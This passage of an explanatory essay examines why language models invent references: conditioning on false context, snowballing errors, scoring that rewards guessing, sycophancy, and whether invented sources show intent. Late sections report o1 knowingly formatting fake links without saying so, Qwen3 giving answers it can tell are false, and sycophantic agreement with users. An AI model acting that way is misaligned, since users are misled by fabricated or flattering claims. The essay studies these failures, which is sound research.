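Sadi and colleagues also tested Mamba models, which learned from the same text as Pythia, one of the transformer families, but combine information across a text in a different way. At 2.8 billion parameters, the Mamba model repeated the falsehood in 76.3% of the 31-line cases, compared with 95.5% for Pythia. So how strongly a model conditions on an assertion depends on its design as well as its training text.

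These results are compatible with those from the scientist questions, where models gave too little weight to the decisive part of the prompt. A model could copy the answer from the planted text, but the scientist questions required it to recall facts about each candidate. Adding profiles of both scientists to the prompt reduced the highest error rate to 3.4%.

More recent models are also sensitive to false context. *PHRBench* (2026) adds background passages to 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question has one accurate version and several versions with a falsehood. No version gives away the answer. All 18 models did worse with the false passages, by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7% correct.

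In several model families, larger models lost more points of accuracy, but they also started with higher accuracy. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 4.0 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 8.0 points in the 72-billion-parameter model, about 15–16% of the original accuracy in both cases. For Llama 3.1, the proportional loss grew with model size, from about 7% to 15%. Larger models also corrected the falsehood more often, but correcting it and then reaching the right answer remained fairly rare. *PHRBench* measures damage to answers, not invented support, so it shows only that current models still condition on false statements.

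### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested what happens after a model gives a wrong answer. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The questions were of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models started with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working anything out. ChatGPT got about 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 about 17%.

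Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. It also said that a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and gave John P. Hale as an example. When the researchers asked in a separate conversation whether Hale had gone there, GPT-4 said no and named Bowdoin College. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false justifications as wrong when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, and suggest that it happens because training teaches models to continue a text consistently.

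Sun and colleagues explain snowballing in the same way as the Elton John error. A false premise, or a series of wrong answers, strengthens the association between the text so far and a false continuation.

The false justifications are a simple kind of invented evidence, and a standing bias is unlikely to have caused them. It would be strange for a model to be biased toward the claim that 9,677 is not prime. The wrong answer was also "No" for the prime numbers but "Yes" for the senators and flights, and the invented evidence supported the answer in each case.

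The recognition rates may be too high, though. All the numbers were prime, so when the researchers asked whether a proposed factor divided one of them, the correct answer was "No". The same was true when they asked whether a nonexistent flight was valid. A model that generally tends to say "No" would therefore appear to recognize its mistakes.

Even if the rates are accurate, they may not apply to invented references. A model can check a claimed factor with arithmetic and a claimed flight by rereading the prompt, but without search it has no comparable way to check whether Halvorsen and Pike wrote a paper.

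A second experiment by Sadi and colleagues is closer to that situation. They took 111 wrong answers from three post-trained models, one of them a reasoning model, replaced the first false fact in each, and had the model continue from the edited text. When the replacement was the correct fact, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But a different false fact reduced later errors about as much, and the models gave the correct fact in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked for it separately.

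On obscure questions, the first error usually came from missing knowledge. The later errors depended on the preceding text, as conditioning predicts, but replacing a falsehood with the truth had no clear advantage over replacing it with another falsehood. This is possibly because the researchers had selected the original answers for containing errors, which made them unusually bad, so almost any new continuation would have been better. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that context influences later errors than that one falsehood leads to another.

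Chakrabarti tested whether unsupported claims tend to follow one another in ordinary long answers. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. After a supported claim, the probability that the next was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. After an unsupported claim, it fell less, to about 50%.

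Difficult topics could produce runs of false claims without any snowballing, so Chakrabarti considered only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. This may not fully remove the effect of difficulty, because neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure detail.

Chakrabarti also changed the models' next-token probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim. The method compares the model with a stronger one and lowers the probability of tokens on which the two disagree much more or much less than average. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This result is better evidence of a causal effect than the ratios, but the stronger model may also have contributed knowledge, even though the method was designed to keep the average disagreement constant.

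### Whether reasoning models also snowball

Snowballing, as described in 2023, depended on models that answered first and explained afterwards. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that this helps. When they added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the errors disappeared on questions about senators and fell to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. But GPT-4 still snowballed in about 95% of the cases it got wrong, because mistakes in early steps carried over into later ones.

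*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning models. Earlier steps can lead a model to state something false, even though it gets that step right when given it alone.

Reasoning also seems to help only some of the time on the scientist questions. With more thinking, Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. GPT's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose from 2.5% to 3.2%.

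Snowballing therefore probably still occurs in reasoning models, but they have more opportunity to find a mistake before answering. The evidence is indirect because Chakrabarti's analysis excludes reasoning chains, and neither the scientist questions nor the 2023 experiments included a request for references.

### Arguing a claim and then its negation

If the preceding text determines which side the invented evidence supports, reversing the claim should reverse the evidence. If the model instead has a fixed bias towards one side, some of the evidence should still support that side after the reversal, or the model should provide evidence more often when the claim favours that side.

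To test this, researchers could ask a model to argue that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and, in a separate conversation, that it is not. They would keep the wording otherwise the same and repeat each request many times. For each side, they would count how often the model declines, cites a real source or invents one, and check whether each source supports the assigned side.

Suppose the model invents supporting sources in 60 out of 100 answers arguing for one side and 58 out of 100 arguing for the other. The assigned side would then be enough to explain which claim the invented evidence supports. If the numbers were 60 and 20, something other than the assigned side would also matter.

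The Great Wall is not an ideal subject because only one side is true. A model that argues the true side can cite real sources, so it may invent fewer. A better test would use claims with similar amounts of real evidence on both sides, or none on either, such as claims about which of two fictitious villages is older. The test should also include a neutral question, because a bias might affect which side a model chooses, and telling it which side to argue would hide that.

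Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) ran something close to part of this test in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*. They gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 political statements, four true and eight false, and repeated each one 160 times. They prompted the models to prove the true statements and disprove the false ones, using facts from ten named news outlets, and to provide links or headlines.

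The researchers then searched a news database for each headline. They found nothing similar for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 complete citations, 322 of Gemini's 344 and 1,795 of Claude's 1,805. Some of these articles may exist, because the search could have missed them. Many other entries lacked a headline or a source, especially Gemini's. In one example, Gemini generated a statement that it could not give links because it could not search the news.

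One false statement was that US population trends had never recovered since COVID in 2020. To disprove it, GPT-4o mini cited a New York Times article called "U.S. Population Growth Rebounds After Pandemic Slowdown". Claude attributed an almost identical headline to CNN. The headline suits the task, and either outlet could plausibly have run it.

In this study the instructions always matched the truth, so the models were producing apparently invented evidence for true conclusions. Like the Just Facts results, this counts against a cause that favours only falsehoods. It fits conditioning, but it does not rule out a standing bias, because the models never argued both sides of the same statement. Proma and colleagues also did not report citation results separately for true and false statements.

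The researchers did find that the models mostly cited The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, and rarely cited Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner. They interpret this as a preference for left-leaning sources. It could also reflect how often each outlet appears in the training text, or which outlets tend to argue the side the models had to take. Having the models argue the opposite side of each statement would help separate these explanations.

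Vykopal and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed the user's attitude. They selected 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked and put each one to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in six wordings. Three came from a user who wanted to check the claim and three from a user who believed it. The assistants had to search the web, and the researchers measured what share of the rated sources cited by the assistants had low credibility.

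| Assistant | User checks the claim | User believes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.81% | 2.73% |
| GPT-5 | 1.87% | 2.20% |
| Perplexity | 0.76% | 0.63% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.03% | 1.10% |

The differences between the two kinds of user are small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for every assistant. The subject made a larger difference. For GPT-4o, the share was 1.26% on health and 4.55% on the war between Russia and Ukraine, where most of the disinformation sources that the assistants cited were Russian propaganda sites.

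This study is weak evidence about invented sources, because it measures the quality of pages that the assistants found. A believer's wording could also change the search query, and therefore the results, without changing how the model weighs evidence. Both kinds of user asked about the same false claim, so the study does not show what would happen if a user believed the claim was false.

If a proper test found an asymmetry, it would show that the assigned side does not fully determine the support, but frequency could still be the cause. In the Great Wall example, which uses invented numbers, a model gives supporting evidence with probability 0.6 after an assertion of visibility and 0.5 after a denial, and the difference comes entirely from the counts. Post-training could also cause an asymmetry by making a model decline to argue one side, and so could a search engine that returns more pages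 for one side.

Researchers could separate these causes by switching off search and comparing the base model with the post-trained version. For a model with public training text, such as OLMo, they could also count how often evidence follows each side of the claim in that text. If the asymmetry appeared only in the post-trained version, pretraining frequencies alone could not explain it.

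## What training after the corpus adds

Commercial chatbots go through post-training, so some of their invented sources might come from the rewards used in that stage. To judge whether frequency alone can explain the inventions, we first need to know whether base models, which haven't had post-training, make things up too.

### Whether base models already invent sources

If base models invent sources, post-training is not necessary for invention, though it may change how often and how confidently a model invents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues expect base models to fabricate facts such as birthdays even if the training text has no errors and includes plenty of abstentions (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026, the *Nature* version of their 2025 paper).

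A base model can abstain, but pretraining pushes it to do so about as often as abstentions appear in the text. They are probably rare there, because people who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom write that they don't know it. The film-fact models that Miao and Kearns built invented statements even though their training used no rewards or ratings.

The evidence about references is less direct, because Naser and Rao and colleagues audited finished chatbots. A better test would be to have a base model continue a bibliography, look up each entry, and then do the same with the post-trained version. We expect the base model would invent many entries. Bibliographies almost never contain admissions of ignorance, so the model will write another entry even if it has memorized no suitable paper. Base models also make up birthdays, so it would be strange if they listed only real papers. We are inferring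 this from how base models work, without having counted their invented references.

### The incentive to guess

Post-trained models often guess too. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. All three answers were wrong, and none was "I don't know". Claude's answer was "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the initials.

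"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes this kind of guessing partly to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, so over 3,650 questions it will earn about ten points more than a model that says it doesn't know. The same applies to models with web search whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

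A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a reference is right. Its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should give the reference. If it is only 60% confident, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Without the penalty, it should give both references. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for this threshold as two points, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

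A test can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. The model should then give the reference only if its chance of being right is above 0.75.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 difficult questions during reinforcement learning, which makes answers with better scores more likely. It abstains on 600, for zero points, and guesses on 400, getting 20 right for one point each. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the guesses average 0.05 points, so training pushes the model towards guessing. With a penalty of three points, they average 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8, so training pushes the model towards abstaining, even though the training corpus is the same.

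No correct study supports a false claim. If the grader checks every reference and doesn't penalize wrong answers, an invented study scores zero, the same as an abstention. Inventing one therefore doesn't raise the score, but a model that has learned to guess on other questions may still do it.

The incentive is stronger if the grader can be fooled. If a grader accepts an invented reference with probability q, the same calculation as before shows that inventing one raises the expected score whenever q is greater than t. A three-point penalty would not discourage invention if the grader accepted more than three quarters of invented references. This could happen if human raters judge references by how convincing they look. Automatic graders have a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, even in mathematics.

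The incentive argument holds only if developers care about these scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, rates answers to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Saying "I don't know" could therefore score lower than giving an answer with an invented source.

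This evidence is about public tests, and a company may use different rewards in training. OpenAI's guidelines rank a wrong answer below no answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests cause hallucinations only indirectly, because developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods. This seems plausible, but a list of benchmarks can't show how strong the effect is.

### Two models with similar accuracy

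In September 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on all 4,326 questions, and also tried a version that told the models to make their best guess. The table shows both sets of results as percentages of all questions.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
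| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| Later test, ordinary question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| Later test, ordinary question | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| Later test, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| Later test, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

In the September 2025 comparison, o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model, but a leaderboard that reported only accuracy would have ranked it first because it got slightly more questions right.

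In the later test, both models got between 20% and 22% right when told to guess, which suggests that they know about the same amount. The large difference in their errors on ordinary questions therefore comes mainly from how willing they were to answer.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. On ordinary questions, about 43% of the answers it gave were correct. When told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, and only about six of those were right, assuming that its other answers stayed equally accurate.

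These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of rewards, because the two models may have had different training corpora and the newer one may differ in other ways. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. This result is easier to interpret because the model's weights were the same in both conditions, so a corpus does not determine a single error rate even for one finished model. But since the prompt changed, a defender of the frequency explanation could say that the model was conditioning on the new instructions.

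Older models also differed in how often they abstained. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini left questions unanswered more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might use their reasoning to detect questions they can't answer. But o4-mini is also a reasoning model and hardly ever abstained, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model abstain more often.

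### The cost of withholding answers

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models on the same questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about one point because of rounding.

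| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar error rates. Gemini answered almost every question and was usually right, while Claude knew fewer answers but abstained on a third of the questions. A low error rate therefore doesn't show how much a model knows.

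The check reduced both wrong and right answers in all four models. GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and seven fewer right ones per 100 questions. Gemini improved less and lost more, with 19 fewer wrong answers and ten fewer right ones. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check for every model.

The check may also help with references, since Naser found that references a model repeats are more likely to be real. However, SimpleQA doesn't include requests for references, and a model can repeat an invented title.

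Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question. The models abstained more when the rule gave more credit for abstaining, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores without the check, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues call this missing ability behavioural calibration, which means answering when confidence is above the stated threshold and abstaining when it is below.

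Real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, and the right threshold depends on the situation. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm, but one about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. The threshold should probably be high for references, because a reader may treat a citation as proof that someone has checked the claim.

The consistency check is not a form of training, so these results show only the benefits and drawbacks of abstention. The evidence about training is less specific. Kalai and colleagues report that several post-training methods based on human or automated preferences have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Comparing GPT-5-mini with o4-mini suggests that a developer can also make a model much more cautious without losing much accuracy. Neither result isolates the effect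 of rewarding abstention or measures invented sources. Models can also be too cautious, since some of those Jung and Gonen tested abstained more often on things that do exist.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Post-training can also teach a model to agree with people too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This may happen if raters prefer answers that support their views and the model is trained on their ratings.

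In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the requests involved deception or illegal behaviour. The difference is relative, so if humans affirmed 40 out of 100 actions, a model at that rate would affirm about 60. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and try to repair it.

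Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give more detail about the tests in an earlier version with the same title. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

The early version also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than the others. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little reason to reduce sycophancy, and that training on user feedback could increase it. They did not train a model on these ratings, so the experiments show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the models' sycophancy it caused.

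The results may not carry over to factual claims. Cheng and colleagues measured whether a model affirmed what a user had done, which is different from agreeing with a statement such as "Nice is the capital of France". If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a model that replies "You did nothing wrong" affirms the user's action but contradicts their statement. We therefore can't use the 49% figure to estimate how often a chatbot would agree that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

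Even so, sycophancy is the most plausible version of the cause that step 4 describes. If a user says that the wall is visible, a model that has learned to agree with users is more likely to endorse the claim. That endorsement makes supporting evidence more likely to follow, as it would in a base model. The tendency to agree favours the claim before the model starts its answer, and it may come from rewards as well as from the training text.

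But sycophancy favours the user's opinion, whatever it is, so it should produce evidence against the wall's visibility for a user who doubts it. It also can't explain cases where the user expresses no opinion. The user in the Great Wall exchange only asked a question, and so did Zhang and colleagues in their snowballing experiment. Sycophancy may therefore make some false answers more likely, but a model can invent evidence for its own answer without it.

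### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers also fine-tune models, continuing their training on a smaller set of examples. This can cause problems if the examples contain facts the model doesn't already know. Suppose an example answers a question about eyesight in space by citing a real paper that the model has not memorized. The model may learn about the paper, but it may also learn to cite papers when it can't recall a suitable one.

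According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later. This may be because the model first learns to answer questions with what it already knows, and only later learns the unfamiliar facts and a habit of answering beyond its knowledge. A developer who tested the model only early in fine-tuning could miss the later increase.

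Miao and Kearns used artificial biographies that were also new to their models. The mixed results suggest that the effect of new facts depends on the model and the training schedule as well as the facts. Neither group's results show how much fine-tuning contributes to invented references in current chatbots.

### One corpus, different rates

To isolate the effect of rewards, suppose a developer makes two copies of a base model and plans to test them on 100 questions. The model's best answer has a 90% chance of being right on 20 of the questions and a 10% chance on the other 80.

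The developer trains the first copy without a penalty for wrong answers, so it learns to answer every question. It gets 18 of the 20 easier questions and eight of the 80 harder ones right, and the other 74 wrong. The developer trains the second copy with a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, and it learns to answer only the easier questions, getting 18 right and two wrong. Both copies contain the same facts from the same corpus, but the first gives 37 times as many wrong answers.

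Real training is less precise than this, and it can change what a model knows as well as when it answers. But there is some evidence that post-training changes a model's errors. GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, and Gekhman and colleagues found that hallucination rates changed during fine-tuning. The pretraining corpus can't explain either change, because it was the same before and after.

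The frequency explanation can reasonably be extended to fine-tuning on written examples, since those examples are training text too. If we count them, fine-tuning changes the frequencies, and a model that learns to cite unfamiliar papers is still following its training data. But the explanation doesn't cover rewards, because the same answers can receive different scores, and the scores can push the same model towards guessing or towards abstaining. The two copies in the example differ in their scoring rule, which a count of the corpus doesn't include.

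Corpus frequencies alone can't determine how often a deployed assistant invents sources, because a reward for guessing in later training may lead it to name a study instead of declining. They can still explain much of what it writes when it invents one, since the reward doesn't supply the surnames, the year or the journal title. The reward also applies equally when the assistant defends a true claim, so it doesn't support the idea that something in the model favours false ones.

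## Whether an invented source shows an intention to deceive

An intention to deceive would be the clearest example of the cause described in step 4 of the argument. A chatbot that wanted a user to believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would have a reason to invent a study in which astronauts saw it, and no reason to invent one in which they didn't. People who catch a chatbot inventing a source often say that it lied. Whether they are right depends on what the model registered about the source and what the invention was for, and they can't determine either from the source alone.

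### Lies, bullshit, confabulation and guesses

*Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?* (Davis, 2023) defines a lie as an intentionally false statement made to deceive. The liar must believe the statement is false and want someone else to accept it.

*On Bullshit* (2005), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, defines bullshit as speech without concern for the truth. Davis writes that bullshitters don't know the difference between truth and fiction, but Frankfurt's definition doesn't require ignorance. Bullshitters may know the truth, but it makes no difference to what they say because they only want to make an impression.

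Confabulation is a term from neurology and psychiatry for when patients with certain memory disorders give false accounts of their own past and believe them. A guess is an answer from someone who doesn't know but hopes to be right.

Suppose a user asks a librarian for the web address of a study, and the librarian writes down an address that doesn't exist.

| | What the librarian believes | What the librarian wants |
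|---|---|---|
| Lie | The address is false | The user to think it is real |
| Bullshit | Could be anything | To seem helpful or well informed |
| Confabulation | The address is real | To give the right address |
| Guess | The address may be wrong | To give the right address |

The librarian could write the same address in all four cases, perhaps by following the journal's usual format and filling in likely details. A guess can also mislead, because a user who isn't told that the address is a guess will probably think the librarian looked it up.

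Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for the second description in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They point out that ChatGPT's function is to produce text that resembles human writing rather than to report the truth. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. In their view, ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions.

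This account applies equally to accurate answers, since ChatGPT generates real and invented citations by the same procedure. Davis accepts this and calls everything ChatGPT writes bullshit. But then the label can't explain why one citation is real and another isn't, or why the invented study supports the claim.

Post-training also weakens the premise. Developers reward correct answers, and GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, so its output is not completely indifferent to the truth. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that such a model still only produces whatever text earned rewards. That may be true, but it is also true of a student who studies only to pass exams, and we wouldn't normally call that student's correct answers bullshit.

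The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander prefers to call the inventions guesses. According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2026), his essay "Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations" (2026) makes the same scoring argument, that training rewards correct answers without penalizing incorrect ones. *Worth Reading* adds that the word "hallucination" is convenient for AI companies, because people are responsible for their guesses but often not for their hallucinations.

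This fits post-training better than pretraining, because log loss in pretraining penalizes misplaced confidence and the model never has to give a single answer.

Guessing also seems to require a right answer, or at least not noticing that there isn't one. A chatbot can guess the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation because the dissertation has a real title. A student can guess at a trick question, but only if the student doesn't notice the trick. No real study reports that astronauts saw the wall from the Moon, so inventing Halvorsen and Pike counts as guessing only if the model doesn't detect that no such study exists.

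"Confabulation" is a popular alternative because it describes people filling gaps in their memory with fluent, coherent stories. But the term implies that the speaker is unaware of the falsehood, which is the point in dispute for language models.

### Asking a model about its own references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues investigated this by questioning the models. They had six models from the GPT and Llama 2 families each name five works on each of 200 computer science topics. They then searched the web for the exact titles and counted those with no results as invented. By this measure, the share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for Llama 2 13B. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

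The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles. In the direct method, they asked whether the work existed, ten times in each of three wordings, and recorded how often the model said yes. In the indirect method, they asked who wrote the work in three separate conversations and measured how far the lists of authors overlapped. When asked about "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", for example, a model listed Mark Braverman and three co-authors in one conversation, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another.

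Agrawal and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it rates a random real title above a random invented one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the question about authors scored 0.88 and the best direct question scored 0.89. The question about authors worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, but neither method was effective for the smallest Llama model.

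Asking a model whether a reference is real worked poorly in *GhostCite*, so users can't necessarily rely on this method despite these scores. The two studies used different models and references and measured different things. A model that outputs "no" for almost every reference will have poor accuracy, even if it outputs "yes" slightly more often for real works and therefore ranks them higher.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is inventing a reference. They suggest the problem may lie more in how models generate text than in what they learn in training. If the same weights can distinguish real titles from invented ones, a better procedure for generating text could use that information.

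But inconsistent answers don't require anything we would normally call knowledge, since even the four-address counting model gives them. After the opening dailynews/health/2019, it continues with wage-study two times out of three and vaccine-trial the other time. Someone who asked it to complete the address three times would get conflicting answers two thirds of the time. The researcher can infer that the model's counts don't settle the question, but the model has no entry for whether an address exists.

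The author test can also fail. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors all three times it was asked. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers were consistent because the title's words are strongly associated with those names, which is an effect of conditional frequency. So consistent answers can indicate a strong association instead of a real work. A model can also recognize a real title without being able to name its authors.

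### Signals inside the model

Asking a model repeated questions shows only its outputs. *Do I Know This Entity?* had already found internal patterns for known and unknown names in a small model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers traced features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular concepts. One group of features promotes a refusal to answer and is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress this group, so when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. With a made-up name, Michael Batkin, the familiar-name features stay weak and the model declines to answer. But when the researchers artificially activated the features for a known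 answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

They also asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper that he didn't write. According to the researchers, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. When they weakened the features for a known answer, the model declined to name a paper. Here the model misattributed a real paper, but the same mechanism could lead it to invent one. It would also help explain "Nash's newsvendor impossibility theorem", where both parts of the name were familiar and only the theorem was new.

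If this account is right, an invention can begin when the mechanism that normally stops the model from answering fails. The model then has to continue with something, and it generates a title from its next-token probabilities. None of these steps requires the model to represent the user's beliefs or plan to change them.

A model's internal activity often differs when it writes an invented name, date or citation rather than a real one. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read this activity and flag the invented items as the model wrote them. On Llama 3.3 70B, the classifiers scored 0.90 on the same scale that Agrawal and colleagues used, while a method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers scored 0.71.

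### From uncertainty to a purpose

A signal that researchers can detect in a model may have no influence on its answer. Obeso and colleagues' classifiers learned which patterns to look for from examples already checked on the web. The model may contain these patterns without using them to decide whether to cite a paper.

The signal may also indicate only that something is unfamiliar. A real paper that nobody has cited and a paper by Halvorsen and Pike could be equally unfamiliar to a model. Someone who has never heard of a study doesn't know from that alone that it doesn't exist.

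Being very uncertain about an answer can come close to knowing it is false, though. Suppose a librarian has narrowed an address down to 100 equally likely possibilities and writes one down. The librarian should be 99% confident that it is wrong, so giving it to a patron as a fact would be hard to distinguish from lying.

We can't apply this directly to a language model because its next-token probabilities are not estimates of truth. A correct token can have a low probability because there are many correct ways to continue the sentence, and a common error can have a high one. The model would be in the librarian's position only if something in it turned the spread of probabilities into a judgement that this address is probably wrong, and that judgement was available when it wrote the address.

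Even a model that registers an address as false doesn't necessarily intend to deceive. A novelist may invent a newspaper article, and a teacher may invent references to show students how to format a bibliography. Both know that their sources don't exist, but neither wants readers to look for them. To show an intention to deceive, we would need evidence that the model invents the source because the reader will think it is real.

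Censored chatbots are closer to that case. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives false answers to some questions on politically sensitive subjects. When a Qwen3 model has to classify its own answers to these questions, it detects the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model does. The model evidently has the correct information and gives a false answer instead. When a model invents a study about the Great Wall, it usually has no suitable real study to hide, though it might be withholding the fact that no such study exists.

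### The brownie links

The best-known evidence for deliberate invention comes from o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Its chain of thought is ordinary text, so researchers can look there for signs that the model was treating a source as made up. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report released with o1-preview in September, gives an example.

A user had been discussing brownie recipes with the model and asked for more references. The chain of thought included a plan to list them clearly and "provide actual or plausible links", followed by a remark that the model couldn't retrieve real addresses and "should format plausible ones". The answer then listed twelve recipes, starting with "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies Recipe" from Sally's Baking Addiction, with a link and a short description of the page. OpenAI reports that none of the twelve references existed. The answer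 didn't mention that the model couldn't open any links.

To find out how common such cases were, OpenAI had GPT-4o read o1-preview's chains of thought and answers for 102,443 artificial prompts and flag deception. It flagged 811 responses (0.79%). OpenAI classified 389 of them (0.38% of all responses) as intentional hallucinations, meaning that the chain of thought contained some evidence that o1-preview knew the answer was wrong, and another 183 as unintentional hallucinations. The intentional ones occurred mainly when a prompt asked for articles, websites, books or similar sources that o1-preview couldn't check.

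The 0.38% is a share of all responses, most of which presumably had nothing to do with references. The rate among requests for references must be higher, but OpenAI doesn't give it.

We also don't know how many of the flags were correct. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal test, but we can learn little from that figure about such rare cases. If the monitor had wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the honest responses, about 500 of the 811 flags would be wrong. It may also have missed deception that wasn't visible in the chain of thought.

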